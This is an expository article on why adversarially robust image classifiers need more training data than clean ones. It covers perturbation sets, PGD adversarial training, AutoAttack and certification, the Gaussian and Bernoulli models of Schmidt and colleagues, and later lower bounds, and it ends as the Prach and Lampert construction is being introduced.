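# Why adversarial robustness needs more training data, and what this means for rare examples

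## What robust generalisation and sample complexity mean

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. A classifier here is any program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes by a rule learned from labelled examples. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), two research groups independently discovered that classifiers are vulnerable to such alterations. Biggio and colleagues treated this as a security problem and showed how an attacker could evade a trained classifier. Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice, and named such altered inputs "adversarial examples".

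Most research since then has concerned attacks and defences. A smaller line of work examines how many training examples a classifier needs to be robust, and whether that is more than it needs to do well on ordinary inputs. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and concluded that robust models need more examples. How far that conclusion holds depends a good deal on what "need" and "robust" mean.

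### Clean error and robust error

Write x for an input, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Suppose that the pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution P, which stands for everything the classifier will meet in use. Its clean error is the probability of a mistake on an unaltered input:

$$\text{clean error}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,].$$

Clean accuracy is one minus this error. Nobody knows P for real photographs, so researchers estimate the error from a test set, a batch of labelled examples the classifier did not see in training.

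Most measurements in this field use four image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, with more than 600,000 training images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to the page of its co-creator Krizhevsky. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images spread over 100 classes, according to TIB's *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024), so each class has about 500.

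To define robustness one must first say what the adversary may do. The perturbation set B(x) contains the altered versions of x from which the adversary may choose. Two kinds are standard. The ℓ∞ ball limits the change to each single number in the input, and the ℓ2 ball limits the overall Euclidean length of the change:

$$B_\infty(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad B_2(x) = \Big\{x' : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

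A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Image files store these values on a scale from 0 to 255, which experimenters usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. With an ℓ∞ ball of ε = 8/255, the adversary can change every value at once by up to 8 steps out of 255, each in whichever direction does most harm, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. A person sees the same picture, perhaps a little grainy. An ℓ2 ball of ε = 0.5 instead limits the Euclidean length of the change across the whole image. The adversary can shift a single colour value by half its range, or shift every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

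*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses these two sizes in its public ranking of robust CIFAR models. Researchers choose such sizes so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the set. For example, an image of a cat should still show a cat after any allowed change. Sets of this type are called ℓp balls. Small ℓp balls leave out rotations, colour changes and many other changes that a real adversary could try, so *RobustBench* calls this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient.

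Robust error is the probability that the perturbation set contains at least one version that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\text{robust error}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\text{there is an } x' \in B(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y\,].$$

Robust accuracy is again one minus the error. The criterion is severe, since a single misclassified version among an enormous number counts as a failure on that image. Both balls contain the unaltered image, so robust error is never lower than clean error, and it can be much higher.

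### How rare mistakes can lie close to almost everything

A classifier's error set, E, is the set of inputs it gets wrong. Clean error is the probability of E, and robust error is the probability that an input lies within distance ε of E. Robust error can be high even when clean error is low, just as most addresses in a city can be near a cash machine even though the machines take up almost none of its ground. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adversarial examples are compatible with good ordinary performance as long as their total probability is small.

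In high dimensions, the smallest change that causes an error can be far smaller than random noise that rarely causes one. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows this for a linear classifier, whose boundary is a flat plane. Suppose random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of an image, and the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is about 0.23, whatever the dimension. But in n dimensions the noisy copies typically lie σ√n from the image, which is about 5.54 for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. A well-aimed change less than a twentieth as long as the typical noise therefore causes an error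 every time, although the noise causes one only 1% of the time. Ford and colleagues also measured several neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat, and found distances close to what the linear formula predicts.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give a cleaner demonstration with artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a directed search found mistakes on the inner sphere at a mean distance of 0.18 from a random point. That is very close for this space, where the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. They also proved that no classifier can do much better at the same error rate. If a classifier gets a share μ of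 the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions, wherever the mistakes lie. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, that is roughly 0.10.

The theorem does not carry over directly to photographs, because they are not spread evenly over a sphere. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that this geometry probably does not by itself explain the adversarial examples met in practice. The geometry does show that a test set, even one of 20 million points, can miss the mistakes an adversary would use.

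### Counting examples

The spheres also show that robustness can require more data than clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues trained a second, simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, so that they could check it exactly from its 500 coefficients. With 50 million training points, every coefficient fell in the permitted range and the network had no adversarial examples. With one million, it still made no mistakes on 20 million random tests, but more than half of its coefficients were outside that range and it had adversarial examples.

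The sample complexity of ordinary learning is the smallest number n of training examples such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over their random draw, the learned classifier has clean error at most η. Here η is the target error and δ is the tolerated probability of missing it, for example η = 1% and δ = 5%. The sample complexity of robust learning is defined the same way, with robust error in place of clean error. The sample complexity gap is the difference between the two.

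The definition does not specify what is held fixed. One can fix a particular kind of distribution and ask how many examples the best possible learning method needs on it, or fix a class of classifiers and ask how many examples suffice for any distribution. A gap between robust and clean sample complexity in the first sense does not imply a gap in the second, because the distribution on which robustness requires many examples need not be the one on which clean accuracy requires the most.

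A separate notion with a confusingly similar name is the generalisation gap, the difference between a classifier's error on its own training set and its error on new inputs. This too has a robust version. In the notation of Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, slightly adapted, the robust error on a training set of n examples is

$$\widehat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[\,f(x') \neq y_i\,],$$

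where the indicator **1** equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A rule that picks, from a fixed class, a classifier with the smallest value of this sum is a robust empirical risk minimiser. The classical case for such a rule is that with enough examples the generalisation gap becomes small for every classifier in the class at once, so that whichever one does well in training must also do well afterwards. "Robust generalisation" is the name for success on that second count: robust accuracy on inputs the classifier has not seen.

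### Adversarial training

For a neural network nobody can compute the robust empirical risk minimiser, and practice relies on an approximation. The count of mistakes jumps between 0 and 1 and gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so training works with a loss L(θ, x, y), a smooth penalty that grows as the network with parameters θ puts less probability on the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

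$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the adversary looks for the version of each image that gives the current network the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep even this loss low. Training uses an average over the training examples in place of the expectation over P.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles the inner step. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats

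$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The method moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of size 2, with ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary training update (stochastic gradient descent) then adjusts the network using the perturbed images and their correct labels, and the cycle repeats with fresh perturbations. Training against a single-step attack takes less computation but can fail badly. At large ε, it produced networks that resisted that attack but had no robustness to PGD.

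PGD finds a bad version of the image, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that gradient methods will not easily find much worse. Still, Brau and colleagues point out that a training procedure that only approximates the inner maximum minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

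### What attacks and certificates measure

The same difficulty affects testing. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for ℓp balls, even with very small networks, so the published figures are bounds. An attack gives an upper bound because the network is certainly not robust on images where the attack succeeds, but may also be vulnerable on images where it fails. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its measured robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

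Weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. They built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Of 49 published models, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in their original papers, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Adversarial training held up comparatively well. For example, the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

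A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. Suppose the vector of class scores can never change by more than L times the ℓ2 length of a change in the input, and the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m. Then no change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the decision. A certified answer can still be wrong, so certified robust accuracy counts only the certified test inputs that the classifier also labels correctly. Another method, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives a certificate that holds with high probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of ℓ2 length below 0.5.

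The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the attacked one. The two are sometimes close, as for one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, which had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. More often the certified figure is far too low, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. Experiments on adversarially trained networks therefore mostly report the attacked figure, whereas the theorems concern the true one.

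### The CIFAR-10 result of 2018

Schmidt and colleagues began by training convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the recipe of Mądry and colleagues, tracking robust accuracy on both training and test images. On MNIST the two accuracies stayed close, and robust test accuracy reached about 90%. On CIFAR-10 a wide residual network came to fit its training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on the test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its clean test accuracy was about 87% (the paper mistakenly prints "test error").

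At the time, 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) now reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The run was important because the network lacked robustness specifically on images it had not seen. It classified nearly all of its 50,000 training images correctly under attack, so it was evidently large enough to do so, and the optimiser was evidently able to find the parameters. It also classified most of the unaltered test images correctly, so it had not simply memorised its training images without learning anything general.

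A generalisation gap of this size could have causes other than a shortage of data, such as the choice of network, and later work on robust overfitting found that part of the gap develops late in training. But Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 images might be too few for a standard convolutional network to become robust on CIFAR-10. They supported this with a theorem about two overlapping Gaussian distributions, where every learning method needs extra data to become robust.

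## A simple model in which robustness needs far more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved their theorem for artificial data that only loosely resemble photographs. Because these data are simple, one can calculate every error exactly and prove a lower limit on the number of examples that holds for any learning method, including neural networks, nearest-neighbour rules and methods not yet invented.

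### Two Gaussian clouds

There are two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, equally likely. A vector θ of d numbers, which the learner does not know, marks the centre of the positive class, and −θ marks the centre of the negative class. An input is the centre of its class plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates:

$$y \in \{-1,+1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt d .$$

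Since θ has length √d, its coordinates typically have size about 1. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 1 can move both class centres to the origin, making the classes indistinguishable. The interesting values of ε are therefore well below 1.

The noise σ is of order d^(1/4), which is far more than 1 when d is large, so a single coordinate carries almost no information about the label. But adding up all d coordinates with the right signs multiplies the signal by d and the noise by only √d.

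In this model one example is enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), the linear classifier with weights w = yx, built from a single training pair, has clean error of at most 1% with high probability. For robustness they used the average of yᵢxᵢ over n training pairs as the weights. This rule reaches a robust error of at most 1% once n is of order ε²√d, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. (For smaller ε, one example is again enough.)

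Their main theorem gives a lower bound for σ = c₁d^(1/4), where c₁ is a constant. If n is below order ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, averaged over the random draw of θ and the training examples. This is close to one half, and no lower bound could exceed one half, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has exactly that robust error. So for a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows nearly as fast as √d, while clean classification still needs only one.

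### Why averaging needs order ε²√d examples

A linear classifier answers with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. It labels an unaltered input correctly when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, and does most damage by moving every one of them the full distance in the direction that hurts, which is −y·sgn(wᵢ). This lowers y⟨w, x⟩ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The classifier therefore gets every allowed version of the input right exactly when

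$$y\langle w, x\rangle > \varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

Over new inputs, the left side is a Gaussian variable with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. So the robust error has a closed form, with Φ again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

$$\text{robust error}(w) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error. The weights w are the average of n noisy copies of θ, so they equal θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n per coordinate. This noise barely affects ⟨w, θ⟩, which stays close to d because random errors in different coordinates cancel, but it increases the length of w to about √d·√(1 + σ²/n).

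For clean accuracy with one example, the fraction in the formula is then roughly √d/σ². It exceeds 2.33, the value for a 1% error, as long as σ is below about 0.66·d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues chose noise that grows as d^(1/4) to keep it near the highest level at which one example is enough, which makes the comparison with robust learning easy to read.

For robust accuracy the numerator must stay positive after the subtraction of ε‖w‖₁. Now the leftover noise matters a great deal, since the adversary exploits every stray weight whatever its sign, and nothing cancels. The sum ‖w‖₁ is at most √d·‖w‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the numerator is positive if

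$$d > \varepsilon d\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n > \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

When σ is of order d^(1/4), this is of order ε²√d. Reducing the error to 1% takes a slightly larger n, because the new input is noisy too. A classifier learned from one example is therefore close enough to the direction of θ to classify ordinary inputs, but its weights are so noisy that an adversary can reverse nearly all its answers.

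Schmidt and colleagues remark that standard margin bounds, which use the separation between classes to estimate how much data is needed, would have hidden the gap between the data needed for clean and for robust accuracy. In the Gaussian model, the estimate from these bounds grows with d even for clean accuracy.

### Why no algorithm can do with many fewer

Averaging needs many examples, but a better rule might need only a few. To cover all possible rules, Schmidt and colleagues asked what anyone could know about θ after seeing n examples.

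They draw θ at random from the standard Gaussian N(0, I), so its length is close to √d, and then draw the training examples. They bound the robust error averaged over θ, the training set and the new input. This average can be taken in any order, so in the proof they fix the training set first and consider which values of θ are still plausible given that set, although the natural order is to fix θ and then draw the data.

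By Bayes' rule, those values again form a Gaussian distribution. Write z̄ for the average of yᵢxᵢ. The posterior distribution of θ has mean

$$\mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

and variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate. When n is small compared with σ², the factor in front of z̄ is small and μ′ lies close to zero, since the data have hardly moved the learner's opinion about any single coordinate.

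Given the training set, a new positive example follows a Gaussian distribution centred at μ′. The spread of this distribution comes from both the remaining uncertainty about θ and the noise in the input. A new negative example follows a Gaussian of the same shape centred at −μ′. If the adversary subtracts μ′ from every positive input and adds μ′ to every negative one, both classes have the same distribution, a Gaussian centred at the origin.

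Any classifier divides the space into a region A₊, where it outputs +1, and a region A₋, where it outputs −1. Let p be the probability that the centred Gaussian assigns to A₋. The classifier errs on a share p of the shifted positive inputs and a share 1 − p of the shifted negative ones, so its average error over the two classes is one half, however it divides the space. Knowing μ′, or even exactly what the adversary will do, does not help the learner, because the shifted inputs contain no information about their class, even when combined with the training data.

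The adversary may use this shift only if no coordinate of μ′ exceeds ε in size. Over random draws of θ and the training set, μ′ is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation s = √(n/(σ² + n)) per coordinate. Its largest coordinate therefore has size sM, where M is the largest absolute value among d independent standard Gaussian numbers. For any algorithm,

$$\text{expected robust error} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\Pr[\,sM \le \varepsilon\,].$$

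With probability at least 1 − 1/d, M is at most 2√(2 log d). The shift is then within the limit whenever n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d), and substituting σ = c₁d^(1/4) gives the theorem. The factor log d enters only here, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to the largest coordinate of μ′, which is about √(log d) times larger than a typical one.

The adversary in this proof is surprisingly weak. It uses the training data and the input's true label but not the classifier, and it applies the same shift to every input of a class. In practice, adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another, which researchers call transferability. In the Gaussian model this follows from the proof, since the same shift defeats both linear rules and neural networks that learned from the same data. Schmidt and colleagues add that the adversary doesn't need to alter individual inputs. It could instead move the two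 class centres once, by at most ε per coordinate, before the test examples are drawn. A learner with too few training examples would fail just as badly.

### An example with 100 million coordinates

The constants in the published bounds are too loose for numerical use, so it is better to work from the exact formula. For example, at d = 10⁸ and ε = 0.25, the proof of the upper bound covers noise up to σ ≈ 3.1 and guarantees success with 40,000 examples, but a single example is enough at that noise level according to the exact formula.

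In this example, d = 10⁸, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 30. A single input coordinate gives the right label only 51.3% of the time, even if the learner knows the sign of the matching coordinate of θ. A classifier that used θ as its weights would have practically zero robust error at ε = 0.25. A robust classifier therefore exists, and any failure to learn one is due to a lack of data.

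With one example the weights are w = θ + noise, where the noise is thirty times the size of the signal. The quantities in the formula are:

- ⟨w, θ⟩ ≈ 10⁸
- ‖w‖₂ ≈ 3.0 × 10⁵
- ‖w‖₁ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁹

The clean error is Φ(−10⁸/(30 × 3.0 × 10⁵)) = Φ(−11.1), which is less than one in 10²⁸, so the classifier would never make a mistake on any test set that anyone could collect. Yet the adversary can cancel the entire average signal once ε × 2.4 × 10⁹ reaches 10⁸, at ε ≈ 0.042. That shift is only about 1/700 of the random noise in each coordinate. The robust error is 1% at ε = 0.033, 50% at 0.042 and almost 99% at 0.05.

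To withstand ε = 0.25 the learner must average more examples:

| Examples averaged | Robust error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 36 | 87% |
| 38 | 28% |
| 40 | 1.2% |
| 41 | 0.1% |

So robustness takes about 40 times as many examples as clean accuracy. The cruder condition n > ε²σ²/(1 − ε²) gives 60, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step overestimates ‖w‖₁ by about a quarter when the weights are mostly Gaussian noise. Robust accuracy also rises abruptly, so someone who measured it at 1, 10 and 20 examples would see no progress and might conclude that more data does not help.

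The lower bound is much weaker for these numbers. Its simplified form, n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d), comes to 0.4, so it rules out no sample size. The sharper probability formula forces an error of one half at n = 1 but gives no useful bound from n = 2 onwards. This formula averages over Gaussian θ rather than vectors of ±1, but that makes little difference at this noise level. The original theorems therefore leave open whether a better rule than averaging could succeed with anywhere from 2 to 40 examples.

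### The best possible learner

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) settled this. For any two classes of data, if a positive and a negative input can be perturbed into the same input, no classifier can get both right under attack. Pairing up as much of the two classes as possible in this way gives a lower bound on robust error, and the paper proves that some classifier always attains it. Finding the best pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

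For two Gaussian classes with known centres ±μ, the solution is simple. The adversary moves the two centres towards each other as far as the perturbation set allows, and the best defence is the linear classifier for the centres so moved. Against an ℓ∞ adversary with equal noise in all coordinates, this means shrinking every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε and dropping those smaller than ε altogether:

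$$w_i = \mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\ 0).$$

This is because each unit of weight on coordinate i adds |μᵢ| on average to the score for the correct class, but lets the adversary subtract ε. When |μᵢ| is below ε, giving the coordinate no weight makes the classifier more robust, even if the coordinate would improve clean accuracy.

A learner working from examples does not know θ but can compute the posterior mean μ′. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that, under the Gaussian prior, the optimal rule treats μ′ as the true centre and shrinks it by ε. In the worked example, this rule needs about 11 examples for a 1% robust error, while averaging needs about 40. At n = 11, the coordinates of μ′ have a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so only about 2% of them exceed 0.25. The rule uses these 2.3 million coordinates and discards the other 98 million.

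Averaging therefore accounts for part of the factor of 40, but no learner can reduce the factor below about 11. More generally, for large d and a fixed ε, the optimal rule needs order ε²√d/log d examples. This matches the order of the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, while averaging needs more examples by a factor of log d.

In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) pointed out another defect of averaging. As n grows, its weights converge to θ, which is the best choice for clean accuracy but generally not for robust accuracy. One of their simulations has 50 coordinates, unit noise and ε = 0.1. The first coordinate of the centre is 0.6 and the other 49 are exactly 0.1. The adversary can completely cancel the signal in those 49, so the best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust error of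 31%. Averaging keeps weight on all 50, and its robust error levels off at 37% as n grows. This problem does not arise in the example with 100 million coordinates, because all coordinates of θ have the same size and shrinking them equally leaves the direction unchanged.

### Other noise and other attacks

Schmidt and colleagues assumed the same independent noise in every coordinate and an ℓ∞ adversary. Dan and colleagues allowed any noise covariance, known or unknown to the learner, and any perturbation set convex and symmetric about the input, which includes ℓ2 balls. They describe the difficulty of a problem by one number, r, which is the distance, in units of the noise, between the two class centres after the adversary has moved them closer together. The smallest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2).

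Two problems that are equally easy without an adversary can have very different values of r. Dan and colleagues compare a centre with 6/√d in every coordinate and a centre with 6 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, both with unit noise. The best classifier has the same clean error on both, about one in a billion. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 6/√d reduces the first problem to guessing but, in high dimension, hardly affects the second.

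Their main result concerns excess error, the amount by which a learned classifier's robust error exceeds the smallest possible one. In the worst case over all problems with the same r, the best achievable excess error is of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n},$$

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The corresponding clean problem, with centres a distance r apart and no adversary, has the same rate. Robust learning is therefore no slower than clean learning once one compares problems with the same remaining separation. The extra cost arises because the adversary has reduced that separation, and since r appears squared in an exponent, the cost can be anything from negligible to enormous. For an ℓ2 adversary and unit noise, Dan and colleagues find that the robust rate is worse by only a constant factor when ε is at most of order 1/‖θ‖₂, by a power of d when it reaches order (log d)/‖θ‖₂, and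 by a factor exponential in d for still larger attacks on widely separated classes.

This result applies to a different regime from the 2018 theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, so it does not replace that theorem. The rule that Dan and colleagues analyse inverts an estimated covariance matrix, so it needs more than d examples (over 100 million in the worked example). The 2018 theorem is about learners with far fewer examples than coordinates, as is usual with photographs.

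The size of the attack matters more for the gap than its geometry. Suppose the adversary has an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, the smallest that contains the ℓ∞ ball of size ε. The lower-bound proof still works, except that the shift μ′ must now have length at most ε√d. Its length hardly varies from one training set to another, so the factor log d disappears, and every learner fails until n reaches about ε²σ²/(1 − ε²), which is also where averaging starts to succeed. In the worked example, that is 60 examples for a radius of 2,500. But a small ℓ2 attack requires no extra data, because the classifier learned from one example keeps its robust error below 1% for every change of length up to about 260.

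Bhagoji and colleagues show that one classifier can have both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy when the two classes are equally common and the perturbation set has the same shape as the noise, as with an ℓ2 adversary and equal noise in all coordinates. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the two aims generally conflict. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) extends the analysis to two and three Gaussian classes of unequal size and finds that no classifier then minimises both clean and robust error. Unlimited data would not remove this conflict, so it is distinct from the sample complexity gap, although the two can look alike in an experiment.

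### How much depends on the premises

The lower bound applies to a learner that knows nothing about θ in advance. Schmidt and colleagues state it for algorithms that work for all or most values of θ, and an algorithm that happens to suit a particular θ can do far better. Suppose the learner in the worked example knows that θ is one of a million given vectors, each a random string of ±1. One training example is enough to identify θ, because yx has an inner product of about 10⁸ with the true θ and typically only some hundreds of thousands with any other candidate. The learner can then use θ as its weights and withstand perturbations of size ε = 0.99.

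Real learners are somewhere between these extremes. A convolutional network's design includes some knowledge of images, such as that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that adding more such knowledge could help make networks robust. The lower bound also doesn't mean that all the data must be labelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in the same Gaussian model, one labelled example is sufficient if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones.

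The result also depends on the assumed noise level. The number of examples that robustness requires is proportional to σ², and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have much less noise in the relevant sense. Even at the highest noise level where one example is enough for a low clean error, the gap is modest in moderate dimensions. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 4.8, one example gives a clean error of about 1%, and averaging five gives a robust error below 1% at ε = 0.25. The theorem shows that the gap can grow without limit as the dimension increases, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many photographs a network needs.

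The model does resemble CIFAR-10 in one respect, since in both a robust classifier seems to exist but is hard to find. Bhagoji and colleagues applied their pairing method to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. They found no pair of images from different classes that an ℓ∞ adversary could make identical until ε reached about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than six times the usual 8/255. This is only weak evidence about the full distribution of photographs, since a larger collection would contain closer pairs. Still, it suggests that class overlap does not explain the low robust accuracy at 8/255.

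The model also assumes that the data are Gaussian. Xiong and colleagues observe that most formal work on data and robustness relies on similarly simple synthetic distributions, whose assumptions are unrealistic for the datasets used in practice. The choice of distribution also affects the result. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, where inputs consist only of +1 and −1, a simple non-linear classifier needs no extra data to be robust.

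Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, drop the Gaussian assumption and ask only that the probability of each label change smoothly from place to place. In one of the simpler cases, that probability changes at a bounded rate, and inputs for which it is within t of one half have a total probability of at most order t. Against an ℓ2 attack of radius ρ, the best achievable excess over the smallest clean error is then, in the worst case, of order

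$$n^{-2/(d+2)} + \rho .$$

The first term is the usual rate for clean learning, which the adversary does not change. The second term does not depend on n, so more data cannot reduce it. On this account, robustness adds the second term but does not increase the number of examples needed.

The two results are compatible because they concern different distributions. Zhang and colleagues consider a class of distributions so wide that clean learning is already extremely slow in high dimension. Halving the first term takes 2^((d+2)/2) times as many examples, so a requirement of √d extra examples would be negligible by comparison. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which clean learning is as easy as possible, which makes the extra requirement easy to see.

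## How the structure of the data removes or enlarges the gap

In the Gaussian model, a classifier can't distinguish a coordinate that the adversary has shifted by ε from one that took the same value by chance. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which a classifier can recognise the adversary's changes and undo them, so robustness requires no extra examples.

### Rounding away the attack

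In their Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1. A vector θ of d such values, which the learner does not know, marks the positive class, and −θ marks the negative class. Each coordinate of an input agrees with its class slightly more often than not:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} \;\;\,y\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12+\tau,\\ -y\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12-\tau.\end{cases}$$

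A small τ corresponds to a large σ in the Gaussian model. If τ is at least a certain constant times d^(−1/4), the linear classifier with weights w = yx, built from a single training pair (x, y), again has a clean error of at most 1% with high probability.

Robust linear classifiers again need many more examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when τ is of order d^(−1/4) and ε is below 3τ, any method that outputs a linear classifier needs n to be at least of order ε²d/log d to avoid an expected robust error close to one half. When ε is about as large as τ, this bound is of order √d/log d, the same as the Gaussian lower bound at a fixed ε, and for much the same reason. Above ε = 3τ, no linear classifier has a low robust error, even with unlimited data.

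One non-linear step removes the gap. Let T(x) replace every coordinate that is zero or more by +1 and every negative coordinate by −1. An adversary with ε below 1 can't change the sign of a +1 or −1 coordinate, so T restores the original input exactly. A classifier that applies T and then uses the weights from one example therefore has equal robust and clean error.

The difference is very large when d = 10⁸ and τ = 1/60, so that each coordinate agrees with its class 51.7% of the time. The linear rule learned from one example has a clean error of about Φ(−11.1), as in the earlier Gaussian example with 100 million coordinates, but an adversary can cancel the rule's average signal at ε ≈ 0.0011. Even a linear classifier that uses θ itself as its weights fails at ε ≈ 0.033. If the inputs are rounded first, one example is enough for every ε below 1.

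MNIST suits this test because nearly all its pixels are black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed layer that computes two numbers for each pixel value x, max(x − ε, 0) and max(x − (1 − ε), 0). With black as 0 and white as 1, the first number stays zero for a black pixel even if the adversary changes it by up to ε, and the second is above zero only for pixels close to white. Networks with this layer needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1 they came close to the best robustness then known, with no other change to the network or its training. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the improvement came from building in a fact about the data, not from extra capacity.

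On CIFAR-10 the rounding layer made no significant difference, as the theory predicts, because colour values in photographs fill the whole range and rounding them destroys information. MNIST is therefore a poor guide to how much data a robust model needs on other datasets.

### A label hidden in a tiny coordinate

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a different distribution that makes the gap exponential. One tiny coordinate reveals the label, and all the large coordinates together also determine it, but in a way that is very hard to learn.

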